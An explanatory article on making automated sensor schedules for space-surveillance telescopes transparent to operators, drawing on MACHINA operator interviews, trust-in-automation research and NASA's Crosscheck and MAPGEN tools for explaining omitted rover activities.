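# Showing operators why an automated sensor schedule was proposed, how likely it is to work and what failure would cost

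## How an automated sensor schedule is made and what the operator must judge

A sensor schedule is a timed plan that assigns telescopes, radars or satellite instruments to the targets they will observe. Each entry in the plan is an observation, meaning one look at one target by one sensor. Software now draws up many of these plans. Northwestern University's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026) describes a scheduling tool that planned observations for the Dark Energy Camera, on a four-metre telescope in Chile, and revised the plan in real time as conditions changed. The United States Space Force has a comparable system, MACHINA, for a worldwide network of telescopes that watch satellites and debris.

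The operator receives a finished schedule and has to accept, change or reject it, usually without time to redo the calculation. An interface can help by showing the goals, constraints and scores that led the scheduler to its choice, and the system's estimate of how likely an observation or the whole schedule is to succeed. It can also show what the mission loses if an observation does not happen, how long the wait is for another chance, and which outside conditions, such as cloud or maintenance, may stop an observation.

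### Why software makes the schedule

*Introduction to the Sky Survey Schedule (SSS) framework* (2025) reports more than 40,000 trackable objects in orbit, including working spacecraft, dead satellites and large rocket debris, based on figures from the European Space Agency and the US Space Surveillance Network. Predictions of where these objects are become less accurate over time because satellites manoeuvre and small errors in orbit estimates grow. Eventually, a telescope pointed at the predicted position will miss the object. Operators have custody of an object while they know its position well enough to find it again, so they must keep observing it to maintain custody.

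Telescopes are scarce by comparison. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues explain in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (2024) that the Space Force mainly uses narrow-field telescopes for the higher orbits, out to the geosynchronous belt, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Routine custody takes up telescope time that is also needed to search the space around a valuable satellite, follow an object through a manoeuvre, measure how it rotates and scan for uncatalogued objects.

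The windows for observing a satellite are also short. A telescope on the ground generally needs the satellite above its horizon and in sunlight while its own sky is dark. Working out these windows is the easy part of scheduling. *Maximizing the Utility of Non-Traditional Sensor Network Data for SDA* (2021), by Dhingra, DeJac and colleagues, describes how Heimdall, the commercial scheduler they develop, does it. For every valid pairing of sensor and object, the software computes when line of sight, lighting and the sensor's capabilities allow an observation. Each object's windows can be calculated independently, so many processors can share the work.

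Choosing among the possible looks is much harder, because a telescope observing one satellite at 21:00 cannot observe another at the same time. A single telescope with 20 observations to make in 20 slots can make them in 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a second telescope would add more possibilities. Both Fitzgerald and colleagues and Dhingra and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the exact best answer to every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

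Working schedulers therefore tend to use heuristics, methods that find a good plan quickly without proof that it is the best. Heimdall runs several algorithms and keeps the plan with the highest score. In one study by its developers, four different algorithms each produced the best plan at least once over seven consecutive planning periods, which is a reason not to rely on any single one. An earlier version of Heimdall's component for ground sensors took less than two minutes to plan 24 hours of work for 30 sensors and 10,000 objects.

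Some schedules can be solved exactly even though the general problem is NP-hard. Shimane's *Multi-Sensor Tasking for Ground-Based Space Situational Awareness via Job-Shop Scheduling Problem* treats each possible observation as a yes-or-no variable and looks for the best combination over a few hours to a few nights. Branch-and-bound algorithms, which discard groups of plans once a bound shows that none can beat the best plan found so far, solve these problems efficiently at practical sizes. It is harder to guarantee that a schedule is optimal for a large network of mixed sensors. In *Space Domain Awareness Sensor Scheduling with Optimality Certificates*, Dhingra, DeJac and colleagues call a fully general assessment of schedule quality intractable and instead apply slow, computationally demanding methods to smaller representative problems. An operator of a large network therefore usually cannot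 assume that the proposed schedule is the best available, even by the software's own scoring.

### From a mission goal to a telescope command

MACHINA (Mission driven, Autonomous, Collaborative, Heterogeneous, Intelligent, Network Architecture) was in beta development when Fitzgerald and colleagues described it. Operators can give it objectives and let the software decide where to point each telescope. An objective is a mission-level goal, such as maintaining the catalogue or keeping custody of one geosynchronous satellite, with a start time, an end time and a priority. MACHINA breaks objectives into intents, each of which specifies a target and the constraints on observing it. The intents lead to collect requests, each an order for one sensor to make a single observation of one target. Within the constraints that the objectives imply, the scheduler searches for the schedule that scores highest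 on a reward function, a formula for rating schedules.

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the origin of collect requests in two different ways. In their text, the intents generate the requests, which then go to the scheduler. In the caption to their diagram, the scheduler receives the intents and produces a schedule made up of requests. The difference affects what the software can explain. If requests exist before scheduling, the software can record each request that lost its slot to another. If the scheduler creates them, a satellite that got no slot may never have had a request, and an explanation would have to start from the intent.

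*SDA with the PTD-R and GEOstare SV2 Nano-Satellites* (De Vries, Golovich and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting a small imaging satellite to MACHINA and receiving its collect requests. A collect request contains information about its creator, the requested sensor and the target. Requests from MACHINA arrive with the observation time already calculated, which is consistent with the diagram, at least for requests that leave the system.

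Someone has to choose the settings of the reward function, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that no single metric captures how good a schedule is in this field. Heimdall's formula, for example, scores each possible observation on factors that include the expected gain in information, the object's brightness, the time since it was last observed, the uncertainty of its orbit and a rating for anomalous behaviour. Each factor has a weight. A weight of zero removes the factor, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. An "optimal" schedule is therefore optimal only under the chosen weights, and it can still be poor for the mission.

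Once the sensors return their images, MACHINA updates its orbit estimates and plans again. Harris, Cabello and colleagues tested this loop in simulation in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability* (2025). In each of ten runs, an uncatalogued object appeared in low orbit and climbed towards the geosynchronous belt, as an anti-satellite weapon might. MACHINA scheduled its first observation after 8.36 minutes on average, and about 62 observations over roughly ten hours. Harris and colleagues judge the coordination of the sensors a success, but the system extracted no measurement of the object while it was in low orbit. The object moved so fast that a short exposure risked leaving it too faint to detect, while a long one risked smearing the background stars, which the software needs to work out where the telescope was pointing. The scheduled observations met every visibility constraint in the planner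 and still produced no data in that phase, so a valid schedule is not enough to show that the observations will work.

Automation also limits how closely a person can check a schedule. De Vries and colleagues report that turning a request into a satellite command took about 15 minutes by hand and takes 16 seconds with software. The number of imaging sessions scheduled in a day rose from about 25 to 700 on one day in July 2025. A person at the company that operates the satellite still checks the commands before they are sent to it. At one minute per session, checking 700 sessions would take nearly twelve hours, so the reviewer needs some way to see which sessions deserve attention.

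### An evening with two telescopes

In a fictional case small enough to work by hand, two telescopes, West and East, share three satellites for one evening. West has a slot at 21:00 and another at 21:30. East has one slot at 21:00 and closes for maintenance at 21:30. Image quality is a number between 0 and 1 that is also the chance of detecting the satellite if the sky is clear.

| Satellite | Priority | When visible | Image quality from West | Image quality from East |
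|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 21:00 only, from both sites | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 21:30 to 22:00 | 0.9 | closed |
| C | 2 | 21:00 only, from both sites | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In this example, the reward function multiplies each observation's priority by its image quality and adds up the results. Only two plans observe all three satellites. In Plan 1, West observes A and B and East observes C, which scores 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = 8.1. Plan 2 swaps A and C, so East observes A while West observes C and then B, which scores 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.6. The scheduler proposes Plan 1 because it scores 0.5 higher, a difference that comes entirely from West's slightly better image of A.

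The formula has no term for weather. That evening the chance of a clear sky is 0.6 at West and 0.9 at East, but Plan 1 assigns the most important satellite to West. With so few options, the search cannot have missed a better plan under the formula, so any mistake comes from what the formula leaves out.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether the operator should accept Plan 1 depends partly on how far she trusts the scheduler. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, and it may not match her trust. For example, an operator short of time may accept a plan that she distrusts.

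Lee and See distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where its assumptions fail, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have done the job. They warn that reliance is often a matter of degree in practice, although they discuss it as a choice to switch the automation on or off. Reliance on a schedule can also be partial, since the operator in the example can keep B where it is and swap only A and C, which gives her Plan 2.

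*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes calibrated trust as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's objective capabilities and actual performance, with neither misuse nor disuse. This is an ideal, and a scheduler's capabilities change from night to night. It may deserve a good deal of trust under clear skies and much less when cloud covers one of its sites.

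Lee and See also say that trust can rest on purpose, process and performance. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, restates the three for people who supervise software agents and robots. Purpose concerns whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended. Process concerns whether its algorithm suits the task. Performance covers its reliability, predictability and capability. The scheduler in the example is being used for its intended purpose, which is to share telescope time among satellites of different priority. Its algorithm suits a clear night but is a poor fit for this one. Its performance can be judged from its record, which would be more useful broken down by site and weather, because an average over all nights would hide the weakness that matters this evening.

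Chen and colleagues sort the operator's decisions by whether the automation was accurate. Accepting accurate advice is proper use and overriding it is disuse, while accepting inaccurate advice is misuse. Overriding inaccurate advice is proper disuse if the operator's correction is good and an error if it is bad. An operator who sees that Plan 1 is risky but responds by dropping A altogether has gained nothing, so she needs to see the alternatives as well as the flaw.

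The scheme fits an alarm or a target detector better than a schedule, because an alarm is right or wrong each time it is used. A sound schedule can fail because a cloud drifts over, and a poor one can succeed by luck. One night's result is therefore weak evidence of whether the operator was right to accept the schedule. A fairer test compares her decisions with what she could have known beforehand, or follows them over many nights.

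### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model divides this information into three levels, adapted from a standard account of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The levels closely match what an operator needs to know about a sensor schedule.

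| Level | What the agent discloses | In a sensor schedule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | The timetable and its objectives | A and B at West, C at East |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | Rationale | 8.1 against 7.6; East closes at 21:30 |
| 3 | Predicted consequences, likelihood of success, uncertainty | Confidence and cost of failure | The chance of detecting A; the wait for its next visible pass |

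Outside conditions belong at different levels. Maintenance at East is a constraint that the scheduler has already taken into account, while cloud belongs with the predictions at level 3. The cost of failure is also hard to assign to a level, because it depends partly on the mission. A scheduler may be able to compute when A will next be visible, but the harm from a gap in custody depends on why somebody gave A priority 5.

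An interface need not always show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for a decision, without the reasoning. They also expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, and propose that the software offset some of this by calculating the projections of success itself.

Chen and colleagues also do not expect transparency to raise trust, since trust should fall if the display reveals that a system is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept the automation's proposals at a high rate when it is right and reject them at a high rate when it is wrong. Their report offers this as a basis for design, and experiments are needed to determine whether operators behave that way. The example shows how a display could be truthful and still mislead. An accurate account of the scheduler's rationale,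 8.1 against 7.6, would encourage the operator to accept Plan 1, but that calculation omits the cloud over West, so the interface has to get the forecast from another source.

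## What space surveillance operators asked to see

Chen and colleagues' three levels come from a general account of how people supervise software, and telescope network operators may have other needs. Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed some of these operators while MACHINA's developers were still deciding what its screens would show. The operators wanted to know why the software had proposed a schedule, how much confidence it assigned to that schedule and what was at risk. They also wanted to see outside conditions that could spoil an observation.

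### The interviews

The interviewees came from three groups. User-developers test new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere, measure how well the system performs, and examine why its observing tasks fail. Detachment 1 of the 18th Space Defense Squadron watches for threats to important US and allied satellites, and its work changes quickly. The third group operates GEODSS, a worldwide network of ground telescopes that observe distant objects. Its work ranges from routine catalogue upkeep to special requests from government agencies. The user-developers already worked with MACHINA, while the other two groups were prospective users.

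The paper's text lists eight participants (three user-developers, four members of Detachment 1 and one GEODSS operator), but its table lists seven, with only three from the detachment. The discrepancy matters little for the findings, because the paper never reports how many people held a given view. Participants had between nine months and 40 years of experience, and the only GEODSS operator had the most.

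Each interview lasted sixty minutes and took place by video call or in person. One researcher led while two others took notes and asked follow-up questions. The team also held a group session with four members of Detachment 1. The team recorded the video calls with permission, but recording was not allowed in the detachment's building, so the evidence from that group is handwritten notes.

The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding out how experienced people make decisions. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes her part in simplifying these methods for people with no training in cognitive psychology. She is a co-author of the MACHINA study and lists it among the extensions of the approach. The interviews had four parts:

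1. The interviewee described the mission and its hardest tasks.
2. The researchers explained what MACHINA does and what its developers intend it to become.
3. The interviewee recalled an occasion that had forced them to improvise.
4. The researchers asked detailed questions about working with automation, such as what history an operator needs in order to anticipate a satellite's next move, and whether the operator sets automatic alerts.

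The questions in the fourth part follow themes from earlier research. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, lists ten such themes, including observability, predictability, directing attention and calibrated trust. The choice of questions probably influenced the answers, because people tend to talk about observability when interviewers ask about it. The study is therefore better evidence of what observability means for a telescope schedule than of whether operators would have put it first without prompting.

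At least two researchers independently read the notes from each interview and picked out "cognitive requirements", the mental work that the operator and the software have to manage between them. All three researchers then independently sorted the requirements by the kind of trust each one supports, and settled their differences in meetings. The paper prints seven of the resulting 22 requirements as examples and does not report how often the researchers agreed before they met.

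### Four conditions for trusting the software

Fitzgerald and colleagues adapted Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust between people for the sorting. In that model, trust depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Fitzgerald's team redefined all three for software and added a fourth condition, task assignment, taken from studies of people working with machines.

| Condition | Between people | For software | Requirements from the interviews |
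|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skills that give someone influence in a particular field | Can the software do what the operator needs? | History that helps operators spot anomalies; help in telling real manoeuvres from noisy data |
| Benevolence | The belief that the other party wants to do one good | Do the operator and the software share a picture of the situation and reason together? | Coordination between telescope sites |
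| Integrity | The belief that the other party keeps to a set of principles | Does the software perform as people expect? | The rationale behind the schedule; a preview of how it would play out |
| Task assignment | Not in the original model | Are people willing to hand over this task? | People set the priorities |

A requirement can support more than one condition. For example, the preview also helps the operator and the software reason together. The seventh printed requirement, for software that reaches high confidence about an object from fewer observations, fits best under ability.

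Benevolence changed the most when it was adapted to schedulers. It originally meant goodwill, which a scheduler does not have, and here it means shared understanding. The paper's example is an operator in Maui who could see what a colleague in Colorado is scheduling, perhaps with a chat window between them. Operators now have little or no information about what other sites need to observe. A chat window would help, but it seems to have more to do with coordination between two people than with either one's trust in the software.

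The new definition of integrity sets a rather low bar, because software can be predictable and still be wrong. An operator who knew that the scheduler in the two-telescope example ignores the weather could predict its proposals, including the bad ones. Predictability does matter, since Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which unexpected behaviour by an AI system damaged people's trust. But the researchers want more than predictability when they argue for showing the rationale. They want operators to see whether the schedule takes account of priorities and of the times when each sensor can see each object.

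Task assignment differs from the other conditions because a better display may not help satisfy it. Interviewees said they would not trust MACHINA to decide priorities, since people may have information about political events or a change in the commander's intent that the software lacks. An operator's refusal to delegate this decision may therefore be a sensible division of labour rather than disuse. Fitzgerald and colleagues still want MACHINA to settle conflicts between competing requests, using the priorities that people have set and the later chances to observe each object.

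### Rationale, confidence and risk

Many of the operators wanted an overview of the network showing where each sensor is, what it has been assigned to do and whether it is observing. They also stressed that they needed to understand the rationale, confidence and risk of a proposed schedule. A more detailed view should list the sensors involved and the outside conditions that might stop them, such as planned maintenance or bad weather. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, this information builds trust because it lets operators judge whether the system's behaviour fits their goals.

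One interviewee wanted to know "where that schedule comes from, what objectives are running the schedule". The operator is asking for a link from each entry in the schedule to the objective it serves, which is easier to provide than an explanation of how the software searched through millions of possible plans. MACHINA derives its observations from objectives, so it could in principle keep that link. In the two-telescope example, a label showing that West observes A for an objective with priority 5 would answer the question without mentioning the plans' scores.

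There is less evidence that operators asked to see confidence and risk than that they asked for the rationale. The rationale is one of the seven printed requirements and is supported by a quotation. Confidence in the schedule and the consequences of failure are not among the seven, and they appear in only one sentence, without a quotation. A designer therefore cannot learn from the paper whether operators want confidence shown as a percentage or a range, or for one observation or the whole night. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite an online survey in which people's trust in an AI assistant depended largely on how clearly it communicated its confidence. But that survey covered tasks such as identifying objects, where a person can often check the answer at once. It is also evidence about how much people trust an assistant, not whether their trust is calibrated.

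Another request came from an operator who was frustrated by failed observations and wanted a button to preview the schedule, because "75 of those fails" had causes that were not obvious to users. The quotation gives no total, and the speaker may have meant 75 per cent. The user-developers already measure why observing tasks fail, so at least some of the missing explanations are probably in the system.

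Operators wanted to see a satellite's past manoeuvres and when it was last observed. One warned that the current system would mistake two objects for each other if they changed places during a gap in observations. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend displaying how often sensors revisit an object and the percentage of time this is below the required rate. An operator could also use the manoeuvre and observation history to judge risk, because missing an observation is more serious if the satellite has just manoeuvred or has not been seen for a long time.

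### A screen drawn on a whiteboard

During the group session, the four members of Detachment 1 drew the scheduling screen they wanted. The researchers redrew it as two mock-ups.

A timeline runs across the top. The operator can scroll back through past observations, marked green if successful and red if missed, or forward through planned ones. One operator said that seeing both would help operators judge the chance of mission success in light of factors that MACHINA might not account for. For instance, a row of red marks at one site might lead an operator to doubt that the next observation planned there will succeed.

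The operators also wanted to set their own alerts. Missed observations are routine, and most can wait until the next scheduled attempt. The operator marks the few that cannot wait as critical in advance. If the sensor misses one of these, the timeline highlights the gap so that the operator can assign another sensor, and then shows when one has been assigned. The researchers suggest a further alert for objects that sensors have missed several times in a row. Letting operators choose their alerts helps them notice serious failures among the routine ones, but only if they recognise beforehand which observations are critical.

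Clicking on a satellite's identifier opens a details window with the site assigned to observe it, the local time there and a weather indicator. The window could also include the satellite's history and its "pattern of life", meaning its usual behaviour.

In the two-telescope example, the operator would find A on the timeline at 21:00, click on it and see that West is assigned the observation and that the forecast there is poor. The forecast is the one important fact that the scheduler's formula omits. The window would not show her that East can also see A at 21:00, or what would happen to C if she moved A to East.

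The drawing also leaves out much of what operators said they needed. Fitzgerald and colleagues label eleven features on the two mock-ups, and none of them shows the scheduler's reasons, the probability of success or the loss to the mission if an observation fails. The operator has to estimate the chance of failure from the weather indicator and the history, and the "critical" mark records her own opinion of how serious that loss would be. Experienced operators may prefer to have the facts and make these judgements themselves, or people at a whiteboard may tend to draw things they have seen on other screens, but the study doesn't show which.

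The design also reflects the work of Detachment 1, the only one of the three groups to take part in the drawing session. Detachment 1 follows particular satellites that may be threats or under threat, and the timeline helps an operator keep track of one such object. Someone who maintains a catalogue of tens of thousands of objects might find it more useful to start from a list of the observations most likely to fail.

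### From requests to tests

Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that few experts are available for study in this field and that cognitive task analysis suits small samples. A single experienced operator can reveal a need the developers had missed, but seven or eight people are too few to show how common a need is across the Space Force, or which of two needs should come first when the screen has no room for both. The MACHINA team helped arrange access to the interviewees, three of whom tested the system as their job, so the group may have been friendlier to it than operators in general.

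The prospective users also faced the difficulty of describing what they would want from a system they had not yet used. Militello asks whether methods that look back at past decisions can help people design for work that does not exist yet. She proposes combining them with other cognitive engineering methods, and reports doing so successfully in military and space operations.

The study's weakest claim is that the requested features would promote trust. The researchers reached it by sorting the operators' requests under the four conditions. They did not measure trust, and nobody built the whiteboard design or used it to accept or reject a schedule. An operator could like the details window and still approve bad plans with it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes the kind of test that would help, in which people use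 an interface in a testbed while researchers measure their workload and situational awareness. To test the whiteboard design, researchers could give operators a mix of sound and flawed schedules, with and without the new screen, and record which ones they accept.

Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviewing more groups of telescope operators and returning to every group once MACHINA was in use. No published study seems to have done this or tested MACHINA's interface with operators. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of a yearly space surveillance conference in Hawaii. The conference's latest programme, AMOS Conference (2026), has several talks on scheduling, but no talk in the technical sessions has MACHINA or operator trust in its title.

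In 2025, Harris and colleagues ran simulations with the real MACHINA software but no operators, and found an obstacle to showing confidence. MACHINA calculates a new object's first orbit from a few sightings, but its method doesn't estimate how uncertain that orbit is. In nine of the ten runs, the orbit was accurate enough for the telescope that first saw the object to find it again for between ten minutes and three hours. The same orbit was too inaccurate from the start for a site directly beneath the object's estimated position. A plan that gave the next observation to a different site could therefore look sound on a timeline but have little chance of working, and the software would struggle to warn the operator without an uncertainty estimate.

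### Trials with operators in 2025 and 2026

*ATLAS* (Ayre, 2026) describes another new system, software that the Space Force accepted for operations in late September 2025. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, which includes Detachment 1, now uses it as a primary tool for maintaining the catalogue and for planning and assigning sensor work. In about six months, operators used it to catalogue more than 1,883 objects and generate over 22.4 million sets of orbital data. These figures show heavy use, but they do not measure how well operators can judge the plans the system helps them make.

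In a neighbouring field, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory prototype interface for people who supervise satellites with advanced autonomy. Its designers expected operators to distrust a system that makes decisions during the mission, because spacecraft teams traditionally plan far in advance. They tried to address this by letting operators redirect the software, limiting what it could do alone and giving operators a better view of the situation. The agenda of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI for Contested Space Workshop* (2025) lists a talk called "HMI Operator Study" by Kyle Dunlap, who presented the satellite programme at the same event. HMI usually stands for human-machine interface, so results from operators may exist, but the agenda gives only the title.

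The largest trials were a series of two-week Department of the Air Force experiments in battle management (choosing and coordinating military actions), in which military operators worked with software developers. According to Air Combat Command's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the third experiment, in September 2025, showed that such teams can decide faster and produce more solutions under pressure. The follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the first three experiments, and Space Force personnel joined as operators for the first time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) reports that six industry teams and one military team supplied software that recommended actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out and added the supporting forces. The operators' job included looking for weaknesses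 in the software's decision logic and reporting them to the developers, who sat behind them.

One Air Force captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the software. The head of the experiment said that the number and quality of plans rose markedly during the second week. By then the developers had changed the tools and the operators had practiced for a week, so the improvement cannot be credited to the software alone. Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office, and the article does not define quality or include measurements of trust or of how often operators rejected a bad recommendation. It also omits the weaknesses operators found in the software's logic, which would have been more useful to a designer than the gain in speed.

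## Explaining why an observation was left out

The timeline that Detachment 1 drew has marks for planned and missed observations, but none for an observation that the scheduler left out. An operator who expected it sees only a gap, with no indication of its cause. A wrongly scheduled observation is easier to diagnose. If a plan points a telescope at a satellite in daylight, the operator can guess that the software lacks a rule about daylight.

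Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, draw the same contrast between misplaced and missing activities for NASA's Perseverance rover. When the scheduler misplaces an activity, users can usually infer which rule is missing. When it omits one, the cause may be one of the activity's own constraints, a combination of them, or something the scheduler placed earlier. Their tool, Crosscheck, looks for the cause of an omission. The rover's planners have much the same problem as telescope operators, since their activities compete for time and equipment. They also treat every activity they submit as mandatory, so they want a reason for each omission.

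### Finding the step where an activity fails

The rover's ground scheduler, Copilot, schedules activities one at a time in order of priority. It gives each activity a time that satisfies its constraints and never moves or removes the activity afterwards. If no valid time remains, Copilot leaves the activity out and goes on to the next.

A scheduler that could undo earlier choices (backtrack) might fit more in, but it would take longer. The mission also wanted a scheduler on the rover, whose processor is about a thousand times slower than a 2016 Intel Core i7 and has many other jobs to do. Even without backtracking, one run on the rover takes an estimated 60 seconds. Copilot uses the same method so that planners on the ground can anticipate what the rover will do.

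The fixed order makes omissions easier to explain, because only activities already in the plan can block a new one. Crosscheck finds the point at which the plan became too full by binary search, which halves the range of possibilities with each try. If the missing activity was 16th, Crosscheck moves it to eighth and reruns the scheduler with only the activities ahead of it. If the activity now fits, the obstacle comes later in the list, and the next trial puts it around 12th. If it still doesn't fit, the next trial puts it around fourth. A list of 1,000 activities needs about ten reruns.

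Binary search finds the earliest failure only if an activity that fails at one step would also fail at every later step. This is a reasonable assumption when activities compete, but not when one activity makes another possible. For example, an activity may require the drill to be stowed, and either of two earlier activities might stow it. A trial run that included only one of them could fail because the other was missing, and the search would then identify the wrong step. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial list contains every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

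*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains how planners use the result. The activity placed just before the failure directly conflicts with the missing one. Planners can change the constraints of either activity, or change an earlier activity so that the conflicting one moves. Changing anything placed after the failure cannot help. Sometimes an activity fails even with nothing else in the plan, and planners may then have to add an activity, such as one that stows the drill.

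Removing the obstacle at this step may not get the observation scheduled, because an activity further down the list may then take the same time or equipment. Planners discover this only when they run the scheduler again.

### Finding the constraints that cannot hold together

A planner who knows which activity is in the way still needs to know which rule to change. For each type of constraint, the scheduler works out the valid intervals, the stretches of time in which the activity being scheduled could run for its full duration without breaking that constraint. The seven types include permitted start times, shared equipment, dependencies on other activities and restrictions during radio passes. The scheduler then keeps only the times that are valid for all seven types.

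If nothing remains, Crosscheck looks for the smallest combination of constraints that conflict. It checks whether any constraint has no valid interval on its own, then intersects every pair, then every group of three, and so on. It stops at the first size that produces an empty intersection and reports every failed combination of that size. Each reported set is a minimal conflict, meaning that its constraints cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed.

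Pairs of constraints would always be enough to explain a conflict if every constraint allowed a single unbroken interval. The shared time would run from the latest start to the earliest end, and those two limits come from at most two constraints. Larger conflicts can arise when constraints allow several separate intervals. Suppose one constraint allows morning or noon, another noon or evening, and a third morning or evening. Any two share a time, but no time satisfies all three. Telescope schedules have many broken intervals because satellites pass repeatedly and clouds come and go.

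The search can become very slow. With *n* constraints there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and Crosscheck recalculates intersections instead of saving them, so Agrawal and colleagues give the worst case as O(*n*2ⁿ). Each added constraint slightly more than doubles the worst-case work. For seven constraints, *n*2ⁿ is 896, which is trivial for a computer, but it is about 21 million for 20 constraints and 32 billion for 30. An operator who clicks on a missing observation wants the answer in seconds, so a display that searched this way could work well in a demonstration but stall on a more complicated case.

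Crosscheck avoids the problem by merging all constraints of the same type before the search, which keeps *n* at seven. The largest conflict Agrawal and colleagues found in realistic plans had three constraints, and seven constraints have only 63 combinations of up to three. Another part of the tool was slower than this calculation. They also point to QUICKXPLAIN, a 2001 algorithm that finds minimal conflicts more efficiently.

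Some activities pass the interval test but fail later, when Copilot adds the heating and waking time they need. Crosscheck then reports why they failed at each time the scheduler tried. However, an energy shortage may build up over the whole plan and have no single cause.

### Satellite B and the East telescope

In the two-telescope example, West observes satellite B at 21:30. Suppose West develops a fault and loses that slot. B disappears from the schedule, and the operator wants to know why East cannot observe B instead.

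B is visible from 21:30 to 22:00, but East is open only until 21:30. The two intervals share only a single instant, which is too short for an observation. Each constraint could hold without the other, so the pair is a minimal conflict. B could not be observed at East even if nothing else were in the plan, so moving A or C would not help.

A useful message would give the cause, rule out the repairs that cannot work and name one that can:

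> B is not scheduled because it is not visible before 21:30, when West has a fault and East closes for maintenance. Moving A or C will not help. East can observe B if it stays open until 22:00.

The last sentence assumes that an observation takes a full half-hour slot. Making B visible earlier would also resolve the conflict, but the sentence leaves this out because nobody can change a satellite's orbit to suit a telescope. A minimal conflict does not distinguish between constraints that people can change and those they cannot. Yelamanchili and colleagues describe a rover activity whose permitted times clashed with a radio pass. Planners could not realistically move the pass or change the rule about what may run during it, so they could only change the activity's permitted times. Crosscheck left planners to work this out themselves, and Agrawal and colleagues listed explicit suggestions as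 future work.

### What planners made of Crosscheck

The developers held weekly sessions before landing in which the intended users built plans and diagnosed the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that feedback was positive and that users could usually tell what to change from the short notes attached to a failed activity, while the valid intervals gave them more context. Some users found terms such as "valid interval" unfamiliar, and they needed to know that Copilot works in priority order to understand the whole display. New users would need more training.

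This is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's developers, who report no user count, success rate or comparison with planners working without Crosscheck. The sessions suggest that a short note on the cause is more useful to most people than a complete picture of the scheduler's work.

Perseverance landed in February 2021, and by March its team was using Copilot and Crosscheck in daily operations (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). Copilot did less than the earlier papers had suggested. It received a plan with the activity times already set and added the periods of sleep and heating (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*). The team also used Crosscheck to understand constraints on activities that people had scheduled by hand.

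The rover began routinely using its own scheduler in October 2023. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) presents Crosscheck as a way to catch an unschedulable activity on the ground, before the plan goes to Mars. Crosscheck cannot fully explain what happens afterwards, because the rover reschedules when activities finish early or late, and its schedule can differ greatly from the one on the ground. The team therefore has other tools that reconstruct the actual schedule from the rover's data. A telescope network that replans during the night would also need a record of each new plan, because an explanation of the evening's plan might not account for an observation dropped at 02:00.

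Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning trust in it was often harder than developing the software. They also warn that extra capabilities can add to operators' mental load. The planning tool exposes only some of the dependencies that the flight software supports, which probably also makes failures easier to explain.

### Recommending a repair

NASA had met the same difficulty with the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, whose planners built each day's plan interactively with software called MAPGEN. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) reports that users especially needed to know why an activity would not fit. MAPGEN could extract a minimal conflict, which is a set of conflicting constraints with nothing superfluous, but that set might contain hundreds of constraints, far too many for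 a person to read under time pressure.

Bresina and Morris shortened these conflicts by labelling each constraint with its source, such as the scientists or the planning software, and merging neighbouring constraints from the same source. In their main example, the user wanted to add a long spectrometer measurement ahead of two others. The activities that had to fit before a radio pass needed about 17 hours, but only 12.5 were available. This conflict had 49 links in the original system, 30 in their simplified model and 9 after merging.

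The explanation first describes how much room the new activity needs, then why the existing plan cannot provide it. The second part focuses on choices the software made, because MAPGEN's screen did not show them. In this case, the software had put the last measurement before the radio pass because the two could not overlap, but the opposite order was also possible.

Identifying that hidden choice also led to a repair. The software recommended removing the last measurement from the plan, inserting the new one, and putting the last one back. MAPGEN moved the last measurement to after the radio pass, and everything fitted without any scientist having to relax a requirement. With Crosscheck, by contrast, planners repair a failure by changing the constraints they gave the scheduler. A telescope interface should look for a rearrangement before suggesting that an operator lower a standard or postpone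 maintenance.

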